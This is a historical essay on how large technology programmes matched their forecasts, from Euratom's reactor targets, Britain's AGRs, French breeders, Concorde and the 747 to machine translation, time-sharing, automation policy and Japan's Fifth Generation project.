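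The national plans of the six Euratom countries added up to only about 6 gigawatts. To show that 15 gigawatts was reasonable, *A Target for Euratom* compared it with Britain's target of 6 gigawatts by 1965, since the six together had three times Britain's population. But Britain had only just trebled its own programme, after its prototype at Calder Hall had run for a few months.

Armand and colleagues admitted that nuclear costs were "always estimates, never proven facts". They expected nuclear plants to cost more than two and a half times as much to build as ordinary ones, or nearly $4 billion extra for the whole target. The nuclear plants would need about $200 million of imported fuel a year, compared with $800 million for ordinary plants of the same capacity. On those figures, the fuel savings would repay the extra cost in about seven years, before interest. If the ordinary plants' fuel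 became half as expensive, repayment would take twenty years.

In June 1967 the six Euratom countries had 2.1 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in use, a seventh of the target, according to Euratom's *Bulletin of the European Atomic Energy Community* (1967). The planners' forecast of fuel imports had, if anything, been too low. Imported fuel supplied 27 percent of the six countries' energy in 1960, and an Italian official writing in the bulletin expected the share to pass 47 percent by 1970. The planners were wrong about price. Their figures imply that imported fuel cost about $20 per ton of coal equivalent in 1957. Ten years later, heavy fuel oil cost roughly $11 to $15 for the same amount of energy, including taxes. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers all imported fuel. The supply interruption they feared came in 1973.

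Missing the target did little harm, because nobody was obliged to build the plants. The three wanted the first orders placed by the end of 1958, when operating results from Britain and America would be available, but did not ask governments to commit themselves to the later plants. They also warned that electricity companies would hesitate to take the risk, and that the target would be "totally illusory" unless governments dealt with this. The companies ended up ordering few reactors.

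Despite the shortfall, Euratom's director for economic affairs proposed in the same 1967 bulletin that the minimum target for 1980 be raised from 40 gigawatts to 60, partly because American utilities were ordering so many reactors. In 1980 the six member states had less than half of the 60 gigawatts he proposed.

Euratom received less than 12 percent of what its six member states spent on nuclear research, according to a text published by the Luxembourg archive CVCE (1997). Each government wanted its contribution back in contracts and laboratories, so Euratom had to spread its research centre across four countries. *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* (Guzzetti, 1995) describes a quarrel in 1965 over which reactors to support. Italy and the Benelux countries wanted American ones, which were the cheapest on the market, but France would not accept this.

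Euratom put much of its own effort into Orgel, a reactor cooled by an organic liquid, because member states were not developing that type themselves. This avoided competition with national programmes but left the project without customers. Euratom presented Orgel to manufacturers in October 1965, years after they had made their main investment decisions. Ministers abandoned the project in 1969. By then the governments had merged Euratom's executive with those of the other European Communities and were financing Euratom's research one year at a time.

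Some of Euratom's work kept its value. Its laboratories and nuclear fusion research survived, and it had helped to build several power stations. Guzzetti thinks West Germany gained most, because its manufacturers learned from the American designs that came with Euratom's agreements with the United States.

### Britain's gas-cooled reactors

Britain, which was not a member, had its own reactor design to defend. In *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme*, a series of posts on the blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones traces that design to the bomb programme. Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to work with natural uranium, whereas graphite absorbs few. Britain had no plant for enriching uranium when it designed its first plutonium reactors, so it used graphite. Calder Hall,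 which opened in 1956, also used graphite, with carbon dioxide as the coolant, and produced both plutonium and electricity. The advanced gas-cooled reactor, or AGR, was a later version that ran hotter, on slightly enriched fuel.

In 1965 the Labour government announced 8 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity, 3 more than the previous government had planned. Its confidence came largely from a comparison of bids for Dungeness B, a power station on the Kent coast. Two state bodies made the comparison: the Atomic Energy Authority, which had designed the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), and the Central Electricity Generating Board, which would own the station. They found the AGR cheaper than the American boiling-water reactor, a light-water design that some British manufacturers wanted to build under licence.

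Kelsey's *When Missions Fail* (2023) uses government archives to identify who had doubted this result. Alec Cairncross, the head of the Government Economic Service, suspected bias. Treasury officials asked why the American reactor was so expensive to build in Britain and how the AGR had become competitive so quickly, but felt they lacked the technical knowledge to contest the answers. Officials at the Ministry of Power feared that the pressure vessel design was essentially unfinished and that changes could raise costs dramatically. The ministry's scientific advisers could not check the comparison because the Generating Board refused to give them the information.

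These doubts would have been more persuasive together, but each department presented a single view to the Cabinet, and the Treasury did not learn of the ministry's worry about the pressure vessel. Kelsey believes the Treasury would have opposed the AGR more loudly if it had known. That might not have changed the decision. In 1966 James Callaghan, the minister in charge of the Treasury, overruled his officials because disrupting the programme might damage exports.

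By 1967 Euratom's bulletin had published a comparison less favourable to the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR). It listed Dungeness B at the equivalent of $220 per kilowatt and planned German light-water plants at $150. The German figures came from later bids, and light-water prices from those years also proved too low. But the gap was large enough to justify asking the Treasury's question again before ordering more AGRs.

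Britain ordered four more stations with advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs) before the first, Dungeness B, had produced any electricity. No other country ever bought an AGR. Three groups of companies supplied the five stations, each using its own design, so the builders learned less from one another's mistakes than they might have. Dungeness B was due in 1970, but the company building it collapsed in 1969, and the first reactor did not start up until December 1982. The station cost more than five times its estimate, or more than twice after adjusting for inflation.

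### Henderson's £4.4 billion

In 1977 David Henderson, an economist who had worked at the Treasury and the Ministry of Aviation, published a cost-benefit study of the AGR and Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. He estimated that the two programmes had together lost Britain £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, at least twelve times what all British universities spent on research and development in a year.

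Such a study compares a programme's costs and benefits with those of an alternative. Henderson compared the reactors with a series of American light-water reactors costing £132 per kilowatt in 1973 prices. The upper estimate of the AGR's loss, £2.1 billion, therefore depends on whether Britain could have built light-water reactors at that price.

Jones doubts Henderson's estimate of the loss. Britain later built one American-designed reactor, Sizewell B, which opened in 1995. In the first post of the Soft Machines series, Jones points out that it should have cost about £800 million in 1987 money at Henderson's price, but it cost £2 billion. Sizewell B is a poor guide to the cost of an earlier programme, though, because it was the only reactor of its kind in Britain and the government approved it after a three-year public inquiry and a serious accident at an American light-water reactor. The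 American plants ordered in the late 1960s are closer in time, and they also cost far more than expected. A British light-water programme would probably have gone over budget too, so Henderson's estimate is likely too high, but nobody can say by how much.

Jones also argues that the AGRs became more valuable than Henderson could have known. Several were still running in 2024, past their planned lifetimes, and they supplied low-carbon electricity when gas was expensive. The government's support for energy bills after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cost £38.3 billion, while Henderson's figure for the reactor loss was about £14 billion in 2021 money. Light-water reactors would also have saved gas, so this is a good argument for having built nuclear power stations but does little to justify choosing the AGR.

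The engineers' confidence is easier to understand given the military history. They had been building gas-cooled reactors for over a decade and had finished Calder Hall on time and within budget. But they had designed it to make plutonium, so its success was little evidence that a much larger, hotter reactor could produce cheap electricity.

Kelsey accepts much of Henderson's explanation, including the influence of state engineers and the poor flow of information between departments, but rejects the claim that the British government learned nothing. In 1977 its central policy staff argued that any long-term nuclear programme should use American designs, which they expected would save £15 billion to £20 billion over twenty years. The staff still wanted two more AGRs built first to keep the nuclear construction industry alive. This was lock-in, because Britain needed the AGR orders to preserve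 companies that it would also need to build a different reactor. The government built the two AGRs and declined to commit to the American design.

### France builds in series

France also began with gas-cooled reactors and had its own weapons programme. In 1967 it was planning a 700-megawatt gas-cooled plant at Fessenheim, in Alsace, and hoped to match the cost of light-water reactors. After President de Gaulle resigned in 1969, the new government separated the military programme from the energy programme. The state electricity company, EDF, chose American light-water reactors, including for Fessenheim, and the manufacturer Framatome built them under licence from Westinghouse.

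After the oil shock of 1973, France committed itself to nuclear power on a scale that no other European country attempted. In March 1974 the government decided to launch thirteen reactors of about 900 megawatts within two years, although no French light-water reactor of that size was yet running. But American utilities were already operating large reactors of the same family, and France and Belgium had run a smaller one at Chooz, on their border, since 1967. France could use this experience because it had given up its own reactor design.

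EDF eventually built 58 light-water reactors in three standard sizes: 34 of about 900 megawatts, 20 of 1,300 and four of about 1,450. By 1990 nuclear power supplied around three-quarters of French electricity, compared with about a fifth in Britain. With one buyer and one main reactor builder, France could apply lessons from each plant to the next, which many American utilities could not do.

Despite standardisation, the inflation-adjusted cost per kilowatt roughly doubled between Fessenheim and the first of the largest reactors, which EDF completed at Chooz in the 1990s.

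The programme also built more reactors than France needed, because electricity use grew more slowly than planners had expected and a programme built around steady orders is hard to slow down. By the late 1980s EDF had several surplus reactors and a large debt. It ran many reactors below full output and exported about a tenth of its electricity. The exports recovered some of the cost, which was possible only because France's grid was connected to its neighbours' grids.

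### Fast breeders

Planners in Britain, France and Euratom expected fast breeders to succeed these reactors. A fast breeder can turn the common form of uranium, which ordinary reactors mostly leave unused, into more plutonium fuel than it consumes. It would be worth its extra complexity if nuclear power grew so much that uranium became scarce. The case for breeders therefore relied on a forecast of uranium supply as well as the growth forecasts behind ordinary reactors.

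Early cost estimates made the breeder reactor look attractive. In 1967 Euratom's bulletin reported a British estimate that large breeders could produce electricity for 0.32 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.45 cents for new light-water plants. Nobody had yet built a breeder of that size. A breeder's core is so small and hot that engineers have to cool it with liquid metal, usually sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water.

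Britain finished an experimental breeder reactor at Dounreay, in northern Scotland, in 1959 and decided in 1966 to build a 250-megawatt prototype there. The prototype started up in 1974 and never reached half its planned output, according to Soft Machines. In 1988 the government announced that it did not expect to need commercial breeders for another 30 to 40 years, and the prototype closed in 1994. Euratom never managed to build the 1,000-megawatt breeder it wanted. *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom* attributes this partly to differences between member states' industries.

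France went furthest. It built a small test reactor, then a 250-megawatt prototype that ran from 1973, and then Superphénix, a 1,200-megawatt plant that began supplying electricity in 1986. Technical faults and legal disputes kept Superphénix idle for most of the next decade. Over its lifetime, it produced less electricity than it could have in one year at full power, and it cost about 60 billion francs, including expected dismantling costs.

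France had developed the breeder reactor in sensible technical stages, but these tested only whether the reactor worked. The need for it depended on the price of uranium, which collapsed after 1979, when the worldwide growth of nuclear power stalled. Superphénix was then still under construction. If France had tied each new stage to uranium prices, it would have had a reason to stop before finishing the plant.

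### Concorde and the American supersonic airliner

Britain and France signed a treaty in 1962 to build an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. They expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million. By 1973 the figure was £1,065 million, according to an account published by San José State University. The account attributes about a third of the increase to inflation, another third to extra development work and a fifth to mistakes in the first estimates. Each aircraft would cost an estimated £6 million, three times the price of a Boeing 707.

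The Concorde treaty had no cancellation clause because Britain had wanted to keep France from backing out. When a new British government considered withdrawing in 1964, it faced a possible French lawsuit.

Few people in the British government expected Concorde to make money. In 1962 the Treasury already considered cost increases certain and doubted that the aircraft could compete with slower jets. Kelsey found that ministers argued mainly about whether the British aircraft industry could survive cancellation, and later about whether cancelling would annoy France while Britain was trying to join the Common Market.

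In June 1970 officials at the Ministry of Technology told their minister, Geoffrey Rippon, that cancelling Concorde would save about £150 million. They offered the alternative of waiting for test flights at full speed in 1971, but warned that Britain would have spent so much by then that waiting effectively meant committing for good. Staging a commitment around a test is useful only if stopping would still save a worthwhile sum when the result arrives. Engineers had lobbied hard for Concorde, but it was Rippon who left out much of the officials' case when he told the Cabinet that it was "too early" to judge.

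Later that year the Cabinet refused to support the BAC 3-11, a large subsonic airliner, partly because it could not afford both projects. Some officials had argued that the 3-11 would do more for the industry.

In the mid-1960s planners assumed that the manufacturers would build 150 Concordes, and the factories could produce three a month. By the end of 1973 the manufacturers expected to sell only about forty. Fourteen entered airline service, all with the national airlines of Britain and France. The airlines paid less than the aircraft cost to produce, and taxpayers in the two countries covered the rest.

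The United States government was meanwhile paying Boeing to develop a larger and faster supersonic airliner. Congress had to approve the money each year, and in 1971 it stopped, before Boeing had finished a prototype. The government lost what it had already spent, but no treaty required it to keep paying. Kelsey suggests that confidence also mattered, because a country that had just put people on the moon could give up an uneconomic aircraft more easily than Britain, which saw Concorde as one of its few technical leads over America.

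Supersonic flight worked, but most passengers preferred a cheaper ticket to a faster journey. The Spectator's *Basic principles* (1977) reported that by March 1977, when Concorde had been in service for a year, airlines on the North Atlantic were competing on price in a way they had not foreseen.

### The Boeing 747

When Boeing began designing the 747 in the mid-1960s, many people in the industry, including at Boeing, expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-distance passenger travel. The 747 might then carry passengers for only a few years, so Boeing's engineers designed it to make a good freighter as well. They made the main deck wide enough for two rows of standard cargo containers. They also put the cockpit above the main deck, creating the 747's hump, so that the nose could swing open for loading.

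This design gave the 747 an unusual shape that it might never need if it only carried passengers, but it meant Boeing and its customers could turn to the freight market if supersonic aircraft took over passenger travel. Boeing therefore did not have to predict correctly whether Concorde or its own supersonic project would succeed.

The 747's freight option did not protect Boeing against a general fall in demand. Boeing had committed to the aircraft early. The airline Pan Am ordered 25 in 1966, nearly three years before the first one flew, and Boeing borrowed heavily and built a huge new factory to produce them. The 747 entered service in January 1970, as airlines were cutting orders of every kind. Boeing came close to bankruptcy, and its workforce around Seattle fell from about 100,000 to under 40,000, partly because its supersonic airliner was cancelled. Unlike Concorde's builders, Boeing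 had risked its own money on the 747, although its workers had no more say in that decision than British taxpayers had in the decision to build Concorde.

Boeing survived and sold more than 1,500 of its 747s over half a century. Most carried passengers, because the supersonic competition never came, but orders for freighters kept the production line open after airlines had turned to smaller, two-engined aircraft. The last 747, delivered in January 2023, was a freighter.

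## Early AI, shared computers and fears of automation, 1954–1974

In the 1950s the uses of computers were much less clear than those of reactors or airliners. Some researchers expected computers to translate languages and prove new theorems within ten years. Others thought they would soon take over most factory and office work. American agencies and companies invested on the basis of these expectations, and in 1962 Congress set up a programme to retrain workers who were expected to lose their jobs to machines.

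### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The operator knew no Russian. The story made the front page of the *New York Times*. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a system with a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings and six rules. One rule chose between two meanings of an item by checking the item after it. For the stem *ugl-*, the computer printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*.

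The designers had picked about sixty sentences that suited these rules. None contained a negative, a question or a second clause. Léon Dostert, who ran the Georgetown side, nevertheless forecast that computers might translate important kinds of text in several languages within five years, perhaps three.

Dostert also wanted to attract research money. Soviet engineers read about the demonstration and had their own prototype by early 1956. The Soviet work seems to have prompted the grant Georgetown received that June. Officially the money came from the National Science Foundation, but it was in fact from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Within months the researchers had dropped the method of 1954. Dostert then let four groups try different methods in competition, a small case of parallel development. When the project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people still had to correct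 the output, and the whole process took longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had paid for most of the American research on machine translation. In October 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the following April the Academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), put federal spending at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins's later history of the committee, *ALPAC* (1996), estimates that only $12 million to $13 million of this went to American research on machine translation itself.

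The Air Force ran a translation service in Ohio in which editors corrected a computer's rough output. It cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, before overheads and equipment, while outside contractors charged $33. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used freelance translators, charged $16 per 1,000 English words. English versions usually run longer than the Russian, so the real gap was somewhat smaller. The Air Force service took 109 days on average to process a document, while the Joint Publications Research Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. Correcting the text and assembling the pages made up over 70 percent of the Air Force service's cost, so a faster computer would have saved little.

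ALPAC also relayed tests of how well people read the Air Force's translations, compared with human ones:

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, uncorrected | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, uncorrected | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

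There was also no shortage of translators. The office that hired freelancers had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation. If machines had halved that, the savings would have covered the $20 million spent on research in about three years, so funding the research was not absurd. The agencies' mistake was funding it for a decade before comparing its costs with those of human translators.

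The committee recommended that the government support the study of language by computer as a science, without expecting practical translation from it. Its chairman, John Pierce, suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year. The committee also wanted work on making human translation faster and cheaper. According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, although several projects had already closed and one at the University of Texas continued until 1975. Nelson (1967) wrote in the journal *Science* that enthusiasm for machine translation had faded.

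Hutchins thinks the committee was right about quality but looked at too few customers. It considered only the American government's need to read Russian and ignored international business. Some of the work found customers elsewhere. Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962, later developed a system called Systran, which the European Commission began using in 1976.

ALPAC was more impressed by computers that helped human translators. The West German armed forces had a computer print a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a trial, translators without the glossary took 66 percent longer on average than those with it, and those with it made a third fewer errors. Such a glossary was a useful investment because it saved time whether or not fully automatic translation ever arrived.

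### Licklider's plan for interactive computing

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist then at IBM, told the committee he would not advise the company to open a machine translation service. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) had already made a broader case for computers as assistants. He accepted that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions one day, but he wanted to know what was worth building before then.

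A study group on the Air Force's future research had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980. Licklider calculated that if close cooperation between people and computers took five years to develop, there would be fifteen years left to use it before 1980. He acknowledged that the forecast could be badly wrong, writing that the fifteen years "may be 10 or 500".

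His proposal made sense even if thinking machines came early, because people would still get ten years of use from five years of development. If the machines took centuries, people would need interactive computers for all that time.

This reasoning also assumed that interactive computers were worth having, and the evidence for that was thin. In 1957 Licklider had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent hours making the results of six experiments comparable, and then saw the answer in seconds. He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample. But a computer could help with these chores without being intelligent, as long as it responded while the user was still working on the problem.

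The computers of 1960 did not do that. In Licklider's example, a military commander would describe a problem to a programmer and wait until the following week for a calculation that took 47 seconds. A large computer was too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so he favoured time-sharing, in which a computer switches rapidly among many users and each can work almost as if alone. He imagined that in 10 or 15 years a network would connect "thinking centers", each combining a time-shared computer with a library.

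The plan would have been less useful if machines had learned to do the whole job by 1965, because people would have had little need for interactive assistants. Even then, much of the equipment would have kept its value, because AI researchers wanted time-sharing too. Licklider was also sometimes too optimistic about particular devices. He reported that several organisations would gladly undertake to build, within five years, a machine that recognised 2,000 spoken words.

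In 1962 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Defense Department's office for long-range research, hired Licklider to direct its computing work. He funded time-sharing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of California at Berkeley and a company in Santa Monica. He also supported Douglas Engelbart, an engineer in California who was designing ways for people to work with text on a screen. Licklider funded AI research too, so the agency did not depend entirely on his view of what would come first.

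Licklider left in 1964, but his successors continued the programme. A manufacturer turned Berkeley's time-sharing system into a commercial product. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated a mouse, linked documents and editing on a shared screen. The following year the agency connected computers at four sites in the western United States. This was the start of the ARPANET, which later developed into the internet. Nine years earlier, Licklider had predicted a network in 10 or 15 years.

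### Simon's predictions and the Lighthill report

Herbert Simon, who helped found the field of AI at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, left himself much less room for error. In 1957 he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and discover and prove an important new theorem, according to the web history *The Lighthill Report*. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

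Simon had some evidence from a program he and two colleagues had written in 1956, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of a famous logic textbook. But these theorems were already known and came from a small, well-defined subject. Like the Georgetown demonstration, the program showed that a method worked on a small problem but gave little evidence of how well it would work on a large one.

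The chess prediction was a timing error of thirty years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more requests to fund AI. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. After two months of reading and correspondence, Lighthill (1972) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that researchers had entered the field with high hopes that were "very far from having been realised". The best chess programs played like good club players. Some scientists were still writing to him about machines that would exceed human intelligence by 2000.

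He blamed much of the disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a chess player has 30 possible moves at each turn. There are 810,000 possible sequences four turns ahead, and about 656 billion eight turns ahead. A program that checks every sequence can look only about one turn further on a computer a hundred times faster. Programs did better when programmers supplied detailed knowledge of the subject, but a program built on knowledge of chess can't solve other kinds of problems.

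Lighthill approved of automation for specific industrial and scientific purposes and of computer models of the brain. He saw little promise in the work meant to connect the two, which was mostly on robots and general problem-solving programs. He expected AI to split up over the next 25 years as its useful parts joined the fields they served. He also refused to base any research decision on speculation about what might happen after 2000, whereas Licklider had made a decision that would hold even if the wait lasted centuries.

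He was right that nobody would build a highly general system in the twentieth century, but too pessimistic about machines that learn from examples. He thought handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach", but in the 1990s American banks began using neural networks, which learn this way, to read the amounts on cheques.

Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered his apparently independent report from the start. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer "quite strong" but leaves open how far it influenced him. Agar also finds that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, so he was likely to be sceptical of general-purpose robots anyway.

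The council published the report in 1973 with several replies. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with it. Donald Michie, who led robot research at Edinburgh, considered Lighthill unqualified and too hasty. In the United States, McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. McCarthy argued that AI studied problem-solving in its own right, whether or not the results helped factories or brain scientists. This is a fair defence of the research, but a funding council could not use it to tell slow progress from none.

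The council reduced its support, and British AI survived mainly at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. In 1982 Needham and a colleague reviewed the field again for the government's research funders and recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Lighthill replied that his report had helped the university by allowing it to reorganise and sideline Michie. Even if he was right, Britain had gone nine years with fewer people trained in AI, a field it now wanted to expand.

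American researchers lost funding for different reasons. In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military purpose, and ARPA began to favour projects with definite targets. One was a five-year programme on speech, begun in 1971, that aimed for a 1,000-word vocabulary. A group at Carnegie Mellon University, as Simon's institute was now called, met the target in 1976, but only for sentences in a restricted grammar. ARPA did not fund a successor at the time, and large military spending on AI resumed only in the 1980s.

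### The computer utility

Time-sharing also attracted companies. In 1961 McCarthy suggested that firms might one day sell computing as a public utility, like electricity or telephone service. This seemed economical because, by a common rule of thumb, a computer's power rose with the square of its price, so one costing twice as much did four times the work. On that rule, a hundred customers sharing one large computer would get far more for their money than if each bought a small one.

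General Electric, which was also selling turnkey reactors at the time, saw time-sharing as a way to compete with IBM, whose computer sales in 1963 were about thirty times as large. General Electric had won a contract to supply Dartmouth College, where a simple programming language called BASIC opened computing to many new users. By 1968 one General Electric computer there could serve 200 people at once, according to Wise. The company planned dozens of time-sharing centres across the country.

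Commercial customers needed a more powerful operating system, the software that runs a computer and divides it among users. In 1964 General Electric joined MIT and Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, to develop one called Multics. Multics was much harder to build than they had expected, and Bell Labs withdrew in 1969.

By then the economic argument for sharing computers had weakened. Integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, made small computers much more powerful for their price. Digital Equipment Corporation and other young companies sold minicomputers for tens of thousands of dollars, while larger computers cost hundreds of thousands. A laboratory that could afford its own minicomputer had less reason to rent time on a shared machine. Planners had correctly expected far more people to want to use computers directly, but had wrongly expected them to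 do it by sharing large machines.

General Electric made transistors itself, but it was badly placed to foresee this and knew less in 1965 than it could have. Its engineers in Syracuse considered integrated circuits a research topic, while its research laboratory considered them a manufacturing improvement, and each group waited for the other to act.

In 1969 General Electric had to decide whether to invest hundreds of millions of dollars more in computers. It asked three executives, none of them a computer expert, and on their advice sold the computer business to Honeywell in 1970. It kept the time-sharing service, which remained profitable for decades. George Snively, one of the company's computer pioneers, later argued that the whole business had been close to making money and that Honeywell collected the profits. Wise reports this view but says that most people judged the venture a failure.

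MIT finished Multics, and Honeywell sold it to a modest number of customers. The project's most valuable result was unplanned. After Bell Labs withdrew, two of its researchers, Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, wrote a much simpler system, Unix, for a little-used minicomputer. A legal settlement kept the telephone company out of the computer business, so it licensed Unix cheaply to universities, and students took it into industry. Unix and its imitators came to run most of the computers behind the internet and much of what companies now sell as cloud computing, which revived the computer utility about forty years late.

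### Automation and jobs

In 1961 American unemployment averaged 6.7 percent, and many people blamed machines. Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in March 1962, mainly to retrain experienced workers whose skills automation had made obsolete. At first, the law reserved most living allowances for unemployed heads of families with at least three years' work experience.

President Kennedy's economic advisers had told Congress in 1961 that unemployment was mainly due to weak demand. They argued that if people and businesses bought more, employers would rehire most of the unemployed, regardless of the machines they had installed. Unemployment did fall, to 5.2 percent in 1964 and 3.8 percent in 1966, helped by a tax cut and then by spending on the Vietnam War.

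As experienced workers found jobs, the programme had fewer of the people it had been created to train. Those still out of work were more often young or poorly educated, and many faced racial discrimination. Congress expanded the programme to admit more young people and to teach reading and arithmetic, and in 1966 the Labor Department decided that about two-thirds of trainees should come from disadvantaged groups. The forecast behind the law had been largely wrong, but the classrooms and allowances could be used for these new trainees. Nearly two million people had enrolled by the early 1970s.

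The training seems to have helped modestly. In a 1978 study, the economist Orley Ashenfelter compared the earnings records of people who had entered classroom courses in early 1964 with those of similar workers who had not. Men gained roughly $150 to $500 a year at first, but about half of that had faded after five years. Women gained $300 to $600, with no clear decline. Ashenfelter also found that trainees' earnings had dropped just before they enrolled. Some would have recovered without training, so comparing pay before and after the course exaggerates the benefit. Even his more careful estimates are uncertain because people were not assigned to the courses at random.

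A group of writers, economists and activists thought retraining did not address the real problem. In March 1964 they sent President Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution"; its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. The revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", their word for the combination of computers and automatic machinery. They believed cybernation would let industry produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer workers. Since wages would then no longer distribute income through society, they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

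Congress responded to such fears later that year by creating a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its fourteen members included the head of IBM, the president of the car workers' union and Philip Sporn, the electricity executive who had questioned the price of turnkey reactors. The commission reported in February 1966.

The commission found that output per hour of work had risen by about 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with about 2 percent in the decades before. This was not the sharp break the memorandum had described, and the commission did not expect one in the next ten years. It blamed high unemployment mainly on the economy growing too slowly. For example, if output per hour rises by 3 percent a year and the number of people wanting work rises by 1.5 percent, total output has to grow by about 4.5 percent to keep unemployment steady, unless working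 hours fall.

Events supported the commission over the memorandum. Unemployment stayed below 4 percent until 1970, and from 1973 output per hour grew more slowly instead of faster. Those years cannot show what would happen if machines could do nearly all kinds of work, which was the memorandum's real subject. But the memorandum was wrong to say in 1964 that this change was already under way.

The commission concluded that displaced workers would need help. Growth in the whole economy does little for a miner whose pit has closed and who cannot move. The commission proposed that the government act as employer of last resort, starting with 500,000 public jobs at a cost of about $2 billion a year. It also recommended a minimum family income, two years of free education after high school, and a national computer system to match workers with vacancies. These measures would have helped poor families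 and unemployed workers whether automation came quickly or slowly. Three union leaders on the commission still complained that the report lacked urgency. With so few people out of work, Congress enacted neither the job programme nor the income guarantee.

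## National computer programmes and robot factories, 1980–1993

By 1980 Japanese companies were taking sales from American makers of cars and memory chips, but in computers they still largely followed IBM. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted them to lead. In 1981 it announced a ten-year project to develop a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary speech. The United States and Britain soon started their own programmes, while General Motors spent heavily on robots, hoping to catch up with Toyota.

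### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Gaines argued in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that the plan made commercial sense. Chip factories were expanding so fast that only households could absorb their output in the long run, and few households would buy a computer that required technical skill. The planners therefore wanted machines that people could talk to. They also hoped computers would translate between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy, fifteen years after ALPAC had advised the American government not to expect practical machine translation.

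In April 1982 the ministry and the computer companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo, with about 40 researchers on loan from industry. The project eventually cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

ICOT based its hardware and software on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given the facts that Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Carl's, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Ann is Carl's grandparent. Each use of a rule is a logical inference. Hard problems can take millions of inferences, so ICOT planned "parallel inference machines", in which hundreds of processors would work on different parts of a problem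 at once. It wanted a first, single-processor machine to make 30,000 inferences per second by the end of 1983. Gaines gives the eventual target for the parallel machines as one billion per second.

To use many processors, ICOT had to change its programming language. It had started with Prolog, a European language that tries one rule and, if that fails, goes back and tries another. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes how a visiting computer scientist, Ehud Shapiro, developed a variant that inspired ICOT's own language, KL1. A KL1 program commits to the first rule whose opening condition holds and drops the alternatives. This was easier to run in parallel, but programmers lost the automatic search, one of Prolog's main attractions.

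According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the ministry divided the project into three stages, planned each in detail only at the end of the one before, and made the budget depend on results. But these stages, like those of France's breeder reactor programme, tested whether the technology worked and not whether anyone would need it.

By that technical standard the project did well. ICOT built machines with 512 and 256 processors, and a theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put the speed target at 100 million inferences per second and judged that the project had met it. A later summary by the Boston Global Forum, *Edward Feigenbaum and Japan’s Fifth Generation AI Vision*, gives the speed as 150 million, still well short of a billion. The 220-fold gain shows that ICOT's processors shared work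 efficiently, but not that they were faster than anyone else's, which is what a customer would have wanted to know.

### How ordinary computers caught up

In the later 1980s the speed of ordinary microprocessors improved by roughly 50 percent a year. A team that spent four years developing a special processor therefore had to make it about five times as fast as the ordinary processors on sale at the start just to match those on sale at the end. Sales of millions of ordinary computers paid for the next improvement, while ICOT's machines had no such market. Bibel, who admired the project, conceded that general-purpose machines could become fast enough to cancel the advantage of specialised ones before the latter were ready.

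Tick, in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), thought critics could fairly call it naive to try to leap past these microprocessors. Software was also a problem. Carl Hewitt, a longtime advocate of a rival approach to programming, argues in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, produced much faster code for a more conventional style of language than for ICOT's.

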